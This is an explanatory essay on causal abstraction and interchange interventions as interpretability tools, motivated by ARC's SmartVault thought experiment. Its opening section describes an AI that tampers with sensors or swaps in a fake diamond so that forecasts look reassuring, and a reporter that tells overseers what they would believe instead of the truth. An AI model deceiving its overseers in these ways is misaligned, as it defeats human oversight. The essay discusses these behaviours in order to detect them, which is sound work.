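# Causal abstraction as a way to find human concepts inside an AI model

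## The vault example and the causal ideas it needs

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. One of its uses is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network passes long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations, through many layers. A researcher who suspects that some activations encode a particular quantity can change them and compare the resulting output with the prediction of a simple causal model.

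The same procedure could in principle find a human concept inside a network that nobody designed to contain one. This matters for AI safety because a network may contain information about a situation that its output does not reveal. The usual example is a diamond in a vault.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The diamond's owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner has an AI system operate them.

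The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge some of the forecast videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast video they should like.

The weakness is that the search selects plans whose forecast video looks good. One plan may drop the thief through a trapdoor, while another may put a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and the forecast videos look equally reassuring. Many of the plans are too complicated for a human to follow, so reading them does not help. More cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

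Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one. That forecast would be hard to get right unless the predictor's computation took the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They propose adding a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

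The task includes only questions with a clear right answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, that is clearly robbery. It is less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years has committed robbery, so the task excludes cases like this.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training a reporter requires questions with reliable answers, and humans can supply those answers only when they can tell what happened. The obvious first attempt is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for a human to notice. The next step is to train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it still answers correctly in hard ones.

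Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from this. To make them concrete, they assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which depends on which and probabilities attached, so that fixing some variables yields likely values for the others. The direct translator takes the values that the predictor has computed for its own variables, maps them onto the human's variables, and reads off the answer. If the predictor's variables reflect a theft, it answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator maps across only the video and the actions, then works out what a human would conclude from seeing them and gives that as its answer. Both terms are still in use; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for getting models to generalise to stronger oversight, introduces the problem with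 them.

In the easy cases the human's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and receive the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the human sometimes gets a label wrong, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the direct translator, which is penalized for the correct answer. The two reporters also give different answers when a stronger search finds a trick that no human could spot in the video, which is when the owner most needs the reporter.

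Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of enriching the data. A human could plan the tampering and use that knowledge to label the result, or AI assistants could help the labellers understand more. They counter each proposal with a better-informed simulator that reasons as well as the improved human could and also fits the new data.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general result along these lines. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a causal model with extra variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an AI can learn the pattern in them, every AI that performs optimally becomes the evaluation simulator.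 If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that doesn't favor some equally capable AIs over others can still produce the evaluation simulator.

The second theorem shows that a risk exists but not how large it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look at more than behaviour. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions with awards of up to $50,000, ARC had already told entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

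### Different variables for the same world

The predictor may represent the world with different variables from the ones humans use, a problem called ontology mismatch. We therefore can't count on finding a component marked "diamond in the vault" that would settle the matter. ARC describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between the two sets of variables.

Some mismatches are mild. A human might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translation then means searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human's categories covers its position.

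Even when the correct translation is known, training may not favour it. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their imagined predictor tracks every cell. The humans of that world observe only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a short list of objects that stay still, flicker or glide. Each object is a pattern of cells. A direct translator has to store the whole pattern for each object, whereas a human simulator has to store only how the objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the direct translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the simulator's grows more slowly. With large enough patterns, a preference for simple reporters can therefore select the simulator over the honest direct translator.

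Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which a predictor's internal quantities might correspond to nothing that a human would recognise as an abstraction, whether finer or coarser than our own. They concede in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both forecast well because each corresponds to reality, so a translation ought to run from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human's variables. This describes what a translation would be but gives no way to check a candidate. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not solve this problem either, because they assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables.

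Suppose a researcher finds a single neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room. The neuron might represent the diamond, but it might equally represent a human's belief that the diamond is there. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest that one might rule out the second reading by looking at how the neuron relates to other neurons. This approach identifies a variable by its causal role, meaning its place in a pattern of causes and effects. For example, a theft removes the diamond, and the diamond's presence affects what the camera records, but a viewer forms a belief only after the recording.

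The question is whether we can turn "the internal variable that plays the causal role of the diamond" into a precise test that a researcher could run on an actual predictor. The test should accept a variable for the diamond and reject one for the mere appearance of a diamond. Any such test requires an exact definition of cause and effect.

### A causal model of the vault

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that compute each variable's value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), which uses the term "structural equation model", gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat is cooked, if there is meat on the grill. Variables are exogenous if their values come from outside the model and endogenous if the model computes them.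 If no chain of causes loops back on itself, the exogenous values determine all the others.

A model of the vault needs only six variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

- S is 1 if a thief has stolen the diamond.
- T is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera.
- D = 1 − S. The diamond is present unless it is stolen.
- P = max(D, T). This is the appearance variable: whether the scene will look to the camera as if the diamond is present.
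- V = P. The video shows a diamond if the scene looks that way.
- B = V. A human who watches the video believes what it shows.

S and T are exogenous. The causal arrows run from S to D, from D and T to P, from P to V, and from V to B. Since max picks the larger of two values, it works here as an "or", so the diamond looks present if it is present or if someone has tampered. Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, which it does 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the vault doctors the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time, for two unrelated reasons.

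The model is greatly simplified. Tampering always produces a perfect picture of a diamond, and the viewer is never suspicious. The model leaves out the clumsy tampering of the easy training cases. It also leaves out a fake diamond on the pedestal, although a convincing fake would affect P just as T does.

With two exogenous variables there are four possible situations:

| S | T | D | P | V | B | Situation |
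|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing has happened |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Camera tampered with, diamond still there |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Open theft |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Theft behind a doctored picture |

In this small world, the direct translator reports D and the human simulator reports B. The two variables are equal in every situation except the last, so training data that contain only the first three situations cannot distinguish the two reporters, however many examples there are. In the second situation, the viewer is right by luck, since the camera would have shown a diamond whether or not one was there.

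The columns for P, V and B are identical, so someone who only watched this system could not tell the appearance of the scene, the video and the belief apart, even with a full record of all four situations. They are still different variables, and the difference shows when someone changes something in the system.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. In the equations, we replace the variable's own equation with the chosen value, leave the other equations unchanged, and recompute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way, and it has no essential connection with human action.

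In the open theft, S = 1 and T = 0. Suppose we intervene to set D = 1, as if a stranger had returned the diamond to its pedestal. The equation D = 1 − S no longer applies, so S stays at 1 and the theft still took place. Downstream, P becomes max(1, 0) = 1, and V and B also become 1. The camera shows a diamond, and the viewer correctly believes it is there.

Observing that D = 1 is different from setting D to 1. If nobody has interfered, the equation for D still holds, so we can infer from the diamond's presence that there was no theft. Suppose thefts happen in one case out of ten. Among the cases where an observer finds the diamond in place, the probability of a theft is 0, written Pr(S = 1 | D = 1) = 0. If someone puts the diamond in place regardless of what happened before, the probability of a theft remains 0.1, written Pr(S = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.1. The word "do" is the usual notation for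 an intervention and comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

We can now return to the open theft and intervene on B. A friend phones the owner, who has just seen an empty pedestal, and persuades them that the diamond is safe, which changes B to 1. Nothing else in the model depends on B, so D, P and V all stay at 0.

Here too, observing a variable differs from intervening on it. Suppose that tampering, like theft, happens in one case out of ten, and that the two are independent. The diamond is then present with probability 0.9. The viewer believes it is present with probability 0.91, because the belief is absent only when there is a theft without tampering. Observing the belief therefore raises the probability that the diamond is there to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. Producing the belief by telephone leaves that probability at 0.9, because changing B does not affect D. Changing D does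 change B, unless the camera has been tampered with.

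## When a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one

The vault model has a single variable, D, for whether the diamond is present. A predictor might instead track the diamond's position, and many positions would count as "present". To decide whether such a predictor contains D, we need to know when a coarse causal model correctly describes a detailed one.

Suppose the diamond can be in any of four cells. Cells 1 and 2 are inside the vault, and cells 3 and 4 are outside. The low-level model has a variable X for the diamond's cell and a variable V for the video. The camera covers cells 1 and 2 and nobody tampers with it, so V is 1 if X is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. The high-level model has only D and V, with the equation V = D.

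Two maps connect these models. The abstraction map, written τ (tau), turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. Here it sets D to 1 if X is 1 or 2 and to 0 if X is 3 or 4, and it copies V. The second map, ω (omega), turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. For example, putting the diamond in either cell 1 or cell 2 becomes "set D to 1".

We can work out what an intervention does in two ways. We can carry it out in the low-level model, let that model compute the video, and translate the resulting state with τ. Or we can translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the high-level model. Causal abstraction holds if both ways give the same high-level state for every intervention that ω translates.

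| Low-level intervention | Result (X, V) | Result translated by τ (D, V) | Intervention translated by ω | High-level result (D, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X to 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Set D to 1 | (1, 1) |
| Set X to 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | Set D to 1 | (1, 1) |
| Set X to 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | Set D to 0 | (0, 0) |
| Set X to 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Set D to 0 | (0, 0) |

The routes agree in every row, and also when someone intervenes on the video. If the diamond is in cell 2 and someone sets V to 0, the low-level state is (2, 0), which translates to (1, 0), and the high-level model also gives (1, 0).

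Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, put this condition in a general form. Their models include chance, so they compare probability distributions instead of single states. For every allowed low-level intervention i, they require

τ(Pr(low-level state | do(i))) = Pr(high-level state | do(ω(i))).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the low-level model and then translate the resulting distribution, while on the right we translate the intervention and then apply it to the high-level model. The high-level model is an "exact transformation" of the low-level one if some ω satisfies the equation and meets two other requirements. First, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that it can be carried out. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if we can add one low-level intervention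 to another without undoing anything, the same must be true of their translations.

A small example shows why order matters. Let Y be the sum of X₁ and X₂, and let X₁ be 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y 0. At the low level, the second step keeps X₂ at 0 and adds a change to X₁. But if ω translates the two situations as "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", the high-level interventions contradict each other, so Rubenstein and colleagues rule out this ω.

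The motivating example is a gas. A litre contains about 10²² particles, but an engineer who heats it wants to reason about temperature and pressure. An exact transformation would let the engineer do so and get the same answer as the particle model would give.

### One intervention with two different effects

If the camera covers only cell 1, τ and ω stay the same because both cells are still inside the vault, but V is now 1 only if X is 1. Putting the diamond in cell 1 produces the state (1, 1), which translates to D = 1 and V = 1. Putting it in cell 2 produces (2, 0), which translates to D = 1 and V = 0. Both interventions translate to "set D to 1", but the high-level model allows only one value of V when D is 1. No equation for V makes the abstraction exact, because V = D is wrong for cell 2 and V = 0 is wrong for cell 1.

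Making the high-level model probabilistic does not help. Suppose that a diamond inside the vault is equally likely to be in either cell. We could then have V equal 1 with probability 1/2 when D is 1. This model correctly predicts how often the video shows a diamond and how a theft changes that frequency, since a theft moves the diamond out of both cells. But its prediction is wrong if someone chooses the cell, because the video then shows a diamond either always or never.

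Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, separate these two situations. Their main definition allows low-level values to be merged only if they have the same effects, which rules out merging cells 1 and 2 here. A second definition merges values that respond to their causes in the same way, so it allows the merger if the odds between the two cells never depend on what put the diamond in the vault. The main definition is the relevant one for finding a variable by intervening on a network, because the researcher chooses the low-level values.

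Other simplifications of X do pass the test. We could use a variable with three values (in view, inside but out of view, and outside), or even one with two values, which is 1 if the diamond is in cell 1 and 0 otherwise. The two-valued variable predicts the video perfectly, but it records whether the diamond is in view, and the owner wanted to know whether it is in the vault. Which mergers are exact depends on which effects the model includes. If the model also included a guard who checks cells 1 and 2 by hand, the two-valued variable would fail, because the guard would find the diamond if it were in cell 2 but not if it were in cell 3.

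Spirtes and Scheines discussed a real case from medicine in 2004, which Rubenstein and colleagues retell. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL therefore raises the total as much as one that adds 20 units of HDL, but has the opposite effect on the heart. This makes "raise total cholesterol by 20" an ambiguous intervention, just like "set D to 1" when the camera covers one cell.

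The total can still be a good variable for other purposes. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a 2024 explanation of the theory, points out that some other disease might depend only on the total. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear models in which one group of variables influences another. The average of the causes is an exact summary if every cause has the same total effect on the second group, because it then makes no difference which causes we change to reach a given average.

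### Why the definition became stricter

Agreement between the two routes is necessary but too easy to achieve. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose we give any two models a single possible starting condition each and allow no interventions except doing nothing. Only one state then ever occurs in each model. If τ sends every state to the one that occurs in the other model, the equation holds, whatever the models describe. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a related example, in which rearranging equally probable values that τ assigns keeps the transformation exact but leaves a map with no causal interpretation.

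Beckers and Halpern first require the match to hold for every distribution over the low-level starting conditions, so that a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide differences. This still leaves the choice of ω open. One of their examples, adapted here to the vault, has two models with the variables D (the diamond's presence) and V (the picture). In the first model D determines V, and in the second the two are unrelated. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting D in the first model, and setting D and V together to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set D to 1" with "set D and V to 1", the results always agree, because the intervention on the second model directly gives V the value that D would cause in the first.

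Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ instead of leaving it as a choice. For a given low-level intervention, they take all the low-level states that have the values it fixes and translate each one with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then setting those variables to those values is the matching intervention. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no match. In the four-cell model, the states with X = 2 are (2, 0) and (2, 1). They translate to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are all the high-level states with D = 1, so the match is "set D to 1". This calculation uses only τ, not the equation for V. When the camera covers only cell 1, the abstraction fails, and pairing the interventions differently is no longer an available fix.

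The result is a τ-abstraction, which has three conditions:

- Some low-level state translates to each high-level state. This keeps the high-level model from containing possibilities that have no low-level counterpart.
- A map from low-level to high-level starting conditions, which also reaches every high-level one, makes the two routes agree. In symbols, τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) for every starting condition u and every allowed intervention i. Here L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches from u under i, H does the same for the high-level model, τ_U translates starting conditions, and ω_τ is the map derived from τ.
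- The allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

A τ-abstraction can still leave out interventions that cause trouble. A *strong* τ-abstraction prevents this by allowing every low-level intervention that has a high-level translation, and these translations must together cover every possible high-level intervention.

Beckers and Halpern use a moving object to show the difference between a τ-abstraction and a strong τ-abstraction. The low-level variables are the object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height can still vary, so under the derived rule this intervention corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. Yet doubling the mass of an object with a given velocity and height doubles both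 energies. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set all three low-level variables at once, but it is not a strong τ-abstraction.

Some high-level variables fail because they constrain each other. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, let one variable count the black pixels in the upper half and another count those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count to 5,000 therefore forces the other to be at least 2,500.

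The strictest definition is *constructive* abstraction, a strong τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable is a function only of its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and any low-level variables outside them are ignored. For example, a model of an election might have 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level variable for each group's total vote. Setting all 33 votes in a group sets its total. Setting a single vote has no high-level counterpart, because it restricts the total without fixing it.

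For the vault, a constructive abstraction would identify a definite group of the predictor's variables and give a rule for reading D from them. It would also guarantee that setting those variables to any values that count as "diamond present" has the effects the high-level model predicts. Beckers and Halpern expected this kind of abstraction to be the most useful in practice.

### Dropping and merging

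Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* and show that the map in a constructive abstraction always breaks down into three operations. The first drops the variables that don't correspond to any high-level variable. The second merges each group of variables that corresponds to the same high-level variable into one variable, and the third merges the values of that variable that correspond to the same high-level value.

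The four-cell model shows the merging of values. For the other two operations, imagine a more detailed model with separate variables for the diamond's row, its column, and the signal in the camera cable. We drop the cable signal, so that the video depends directly on the position. We merge row and column into the cell number X. Finally, we merge cells 1 and 2 into D = 1 and cells 3 and 4 into D = 0.

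How far we merge values also affects how well the simple model explains the detailed one. Geiger and colleagues use a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a target because it is crimson, since the bird would also peck at a scarlet one. Similarly, "the diamond is in cell 1" is too specific an explanation of the video if the camera covers both cells, and "the diamond is in the vault" is too general if the camera covers only one.

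Geiger and colleagues' own example is a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units:

- Y₁ is x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₂ is x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₃ is x₁ + x₂.

The output is half the sum of the three hidden units. For the inputs 5 and 2, the hidden units are 3, 0 and 7, and the output is 5. To simplify the network, Geiger and colleagues drop Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, and merge the pair's values so that they record only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The high-level model computes whether this is true and outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if it isn't.

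They present the result as a constructive abstraction, but it is exact only for interventions on the inputs and the output. With inputs 5 and 4, the pair is (1, 0) and the network outputs 5. Suppose the pair is then changed to (3, 0), its value for inputs 5 and 2. The high-level model still predicts 5, because both pairs mean that the first number is larger. But the network outputs half of 3 + 0 + 9, which is 6, because the pair also encodes the size of the difference and the output depends on it. The simple model therefore gives the right answer for every input but does not correctly describe what the hidden units do.

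Exactness is a demanding standard for a trained network. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also define graded versions in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), as do Geiger and colleagues. These versions measure how much the results of the two routes differ.

### Particles and densities

Constructive abstraction assumes that the low-level variables divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that this assumption is barely restrictive, because any strong τ-abstraction is constructive under a few minor technical conditions. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth objected that the grouping requirement cannot handle a change of ontology.

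Wentworth gives the example of a fluid, which can be described in two ways. One description lists the position and momentum of every particle. The other lists the density of mass and momentum at every point in space. Wentworth regards them as equivalent because they contain the same information, but their causal structures differ. Any particle might collide with any other, depending on where they both are, whereas the density at a point interacts only with the densities nearby. The usual high-level model of a fluid is also about points in space, so its variables can correspond to fixed groups of density variables. They can't correspond to fixed groups of particle variables, because the particles at a given point change from moment to moment.

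ARC's report on latent knowledge describes a similar mismatch, in which a predictor stores the contents of every point in space. In the four-cell vault, such a predictor would have one variable for each cell, recording whether the cell holds the diamond, the thief, both or neither. D alone causes no problem, because it depends only on the variables for cells 1 and 2. But if the high-level model has one variable for the diamond's position and another for the thief's, each depends on all four cell variables, so the two cannot be matched to separate groups of cell variables.

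In the comments on the post, Wentworth withdrew the fluid example as a counterexample to the conjecture, because the fluid model is not even a τ-abstraction of the particles. One difficulty appears in a toy version with two particles, each in one of two cells, where the high-level variables are the number of particles in each cell. The numbers must add up to two, so setting one fixes the other. This rules out strong abstraction, as with the overlapping halves of the pixel grid. Wentworth concluded that τ-abstraction applies less widely than it had seemed.

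Wentworth then offered a different counterexample, in which the low-level model scrambles a set of variables. Two rooms send pictures to two screens, and a switch determines which screen shows which room. The low-level variables are the switch and the two screens, and the high-level variables are the pictures from the two rooms. To find the picture from either room, we have to know the switch's position and look at the correct screen, so the switch helps determine both high-level variables. We can still set either picture without changing the other by fixing the switch and changing one screen. Wentworth thought this was a strong abstraction but not a constructive one, although some other choice of τ might still make it constructive.

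Englberger and Dhami have since argued against the conjecture with a case that matters more for neural networks. Two concepts can correspond to two directions in the activation space of two neurons, where neither direction lines up with a single neuron. Each concept then depends on both neurons, even though we can intervene on the concepts separately.

### Recoding the variables first

Geiger and colleagues deal with this problem by first rewriting the low-level model in new variables, using a transformation that can be undone. Then they look for groups among the new variables.

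For example, a network might store two facts, each 0 or 1, by rotating the pair of values 20 degrees and holding the result in two neurons. If both facts are 1, the neurons hold about 1.28 and 0.60. If only the first fact changes to 0, they hold about 0.34 and 0.94. Each fact affects both neurons, so setting one neuron by itself would disturb both facts. Rotating back by 20 degrees gives two variables that each hold one fact.

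An intervention on a new variable is an unusual intervention on the old ones, because how much each neuron has to change depends on what the network has just computed. Geiger and colleagues work out when such operations still behave like ordinary interventions. The order of two operations must not matter if they target different variables, and the later one must override the earlier one if they target the same variable. Changes made in rotated coordinates satisfy both conditions.

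Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, formally define this two-step procedure. They use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and describe a model by the questions we can ask about it, such as what happens to the output after a given intervention. An abstraction matches high-level questions with low-level ones so that the translated answers agree. They define a distributed abstraction as a reversible recoding followed by a constructive abstraction, and prove that this combination is always a strong abstraction.

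This removes part of Wentworth's objection. In the switchboard example, we can recode the two screens as "picture from room 1" and "picture from room 2", keep the switch as a third variable, and then drop the switch. In the vault with one variable per cell, we can likewise split each cell's variable into a record of whether the diamond is there and a record of whether the thief is there, then group the four diamond records together and the four thief records together. Geiger and colleagues allow τ to leave some states untranslated, so it can ignore impossible ones, such as a diamond in two places. The theory can therefore handle a change from places to objects if someone can find the recoding.

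Recoding doesn't solve the example of two particles in two cells. After any recoding, variables with separate groups can take their values independently, but the two particle counts must always add up to two. We can still compare the fluid with its particles by going back to a weaker definition that allows only interventions that set the whole state at once. But this comparison doesn't tell us what happens if we change the density at one point and leave the rest alone, and a variable's causal role depends on the effects of such changes.

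Neural networks may run into a similar limit. Englberger and Dhami consider three concepts stored along three directions in a two-dimensional space. Researchers call this superposition and suspect that real networks do it on a large scale. A reversible recoding of two dimensions cannot produce three variables that we can set independently, so Englberger and Dhami loosen their definition of a causal model to cover such cases. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features. In Englberger and Dhami's terms, training one amounts to looking for a map from this looser kind of model to one in which each concept has its own variable.

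Lorenz and Tull's definition requires the recoding to be a single fixed function that keeps the network's inputs separate from everything the network computes from them. The recoded model also must not contain causal loops. A fixed function can take the situation into account, as it does with the switch, but only if the variables it recodes include the information about the situation.

Lorenz and Tull also propose a stronger requirement, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares only the results of interventions, while mechanism-level abstraction also matches each high-level equation with a particular part of the low-level computation. In a deterministic model such as a neural network, the neurons for one variable may then help compute another only if the first variable directly causes the second. In the vault model, the diamond's neurons could not feed directly into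 those for the viewer's belief, even if this made no difference to the belief. They leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this requirement.

All these definitions apply to a recoding and a grouping that someone has already proposed. Checking a proposal in full would mean trying every value the low-level variables could take, so Lorenz and Tull include a weaker version that uses only interchange interventions, which set part of a network to values it produces on another input.

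## Swapping internal states to find a variable in a neural network

Researchers test a proposed match mainly with interchange interventions. The maximum-finding network failed such a test when a run on 5 and 4 received the hidden values from a run on 5 and 2.

An interchange intervention has six steps:

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source input and record the activations in the part that supposedly encodes the variable.
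3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations in that part with the recorded ones.
4. Let the network finish its computation and note the output.
5. Run the high-level model on the base input, with the variable fixed to the value it has on the source input.
6. Compare the two outputs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If we copy the part that supposedly holds x + y from the source run into the base run, the high-level model predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source, so an output of 12 would be good evidence that this part holds x + y.

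If the outputs matched for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeded for z, Geiger and colleagues would count the high-level model as a constructive abstraction of the network, although their full definition is stricter.

Trained networks rarely match on every pair. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps after which the network's output equals the high-level model's prediction:

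IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

A high IIA supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT*.

### The hierarchical equality task

A common test case asks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The input is four objects, and the answer is the truth value of

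(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, so it is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). The obvious high-level model has a variable L for whether the left pair matches and a variable R for whether the right pair matches, and it outputs "true" if L and R are equal.

Let the base be (A, A, B, B), where L and R are both 1, and let the source be (C, D, E, F), where both are 0. The correct answer is "true" for each. If we copy L from source to base, L becomes 0 while R stays at 1, so the high-level model predicts "false". If the network also outputs "false" after the swap, the swap must have affected its output, and it can't have just copied over the source's answer.

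This pair doesn't rule out the possibility that the copied part holds the identity of the first object instead of L. The network would then continue as if its input were (C, A, B, B), for which the answer is also "false". A different source, (C, C, D, E), can separate the two hypotheses. If the copied part holds L, the answer should remain "true", because L is 1 in both inputs. If it holds the first object, the swap would again give (C, A, B, B) and the answer "false".

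The choice of pairs also affects what a score means. If L is 1 in half of the inputs, a random swap leaves L unchanged half the time, so an intervention with no effect gets an IIA of about 50%, which is the baseline for this task. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues paid special attention to swaps that should change the output, because only those show that the copied part has an effect.

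### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

Early studies matched each high-level variable with a set of neurons. This is difficult partly because there are so many possible sets. A layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million groups of 16, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that trying them all would take the equivalent of 19 years of running time.

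The other difficulty is that there may be no right set of neurons to swap. For example, suppose the network that stores two facts by rotating them 20 degrees has to output 1 only if both facts are 1. It does this by adding the values of its two neurons and checking whether the sum is above 1.8. This example is adapted from one by Geiger and colleagues.

| Facts | Neurons | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
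| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is right every time. To test whether the second neuron encodes the second fact, we take (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the second fact should make both facts 1 and the output 1. But copying the second neuron gives 0.94 and 0.60, which add up to 1.54, and the output stays at 0.

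The test succeeds if we undo the rotation first. The base activations become (1, 0) and the source activations become (1, 1). We copy the second coordinate from the source into the base, which gives (1, 1), and reapply the rotation. The neurons now hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1.

### Distributed alignment search

We knew the angle in this example, but nobody knows it in a trained network, where the activations may have thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 work, learns the rotation from examples.

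The researcher first chooses a place in the network, such as one layer. Let h_b be the list of d activations there on the base input, and h_s the list on the source input. Each swap then works as follows:

1. **Rotate.** Multiply both lists by a d × d matrix R. The matrix is orthogonal, which means that it turns the space (and may mirror it) without stretching it, so the step is always reversible.
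2. **Select a subspace.** Let the first k rotated coordinates stand for the high-level variable.
3. **Swap.** Replace those k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and keep the other d − k.
4. **Rotate back.** Multiply by the inverse of R, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.

As a formula, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s),

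where P₁ keeps the k selected coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. The swap therefore moves the base activations towards the source along k directions and leaves them alone in all the others. To test two variables together, the researcher gives each its own block of coordinates and can copy the blocks from different sources.

At first R is arbitrary, so the swaps mostly fail. For each base and source, the high-level model supplies the output y* that the network should give after the swap. The loss is

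Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base run with h_new),

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the desired output and the sum runs over the training pairs. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts R in the direction that reduces this loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed. IIA itself would be a poor training target, because it only counts matches and a tiny change in R usually leaves the count the same. The loss changes smoothly.

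Before DAS, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the same training objective to train a network to have a given causal structure. DAS leaves the network unchanged and searches for the structure in it.

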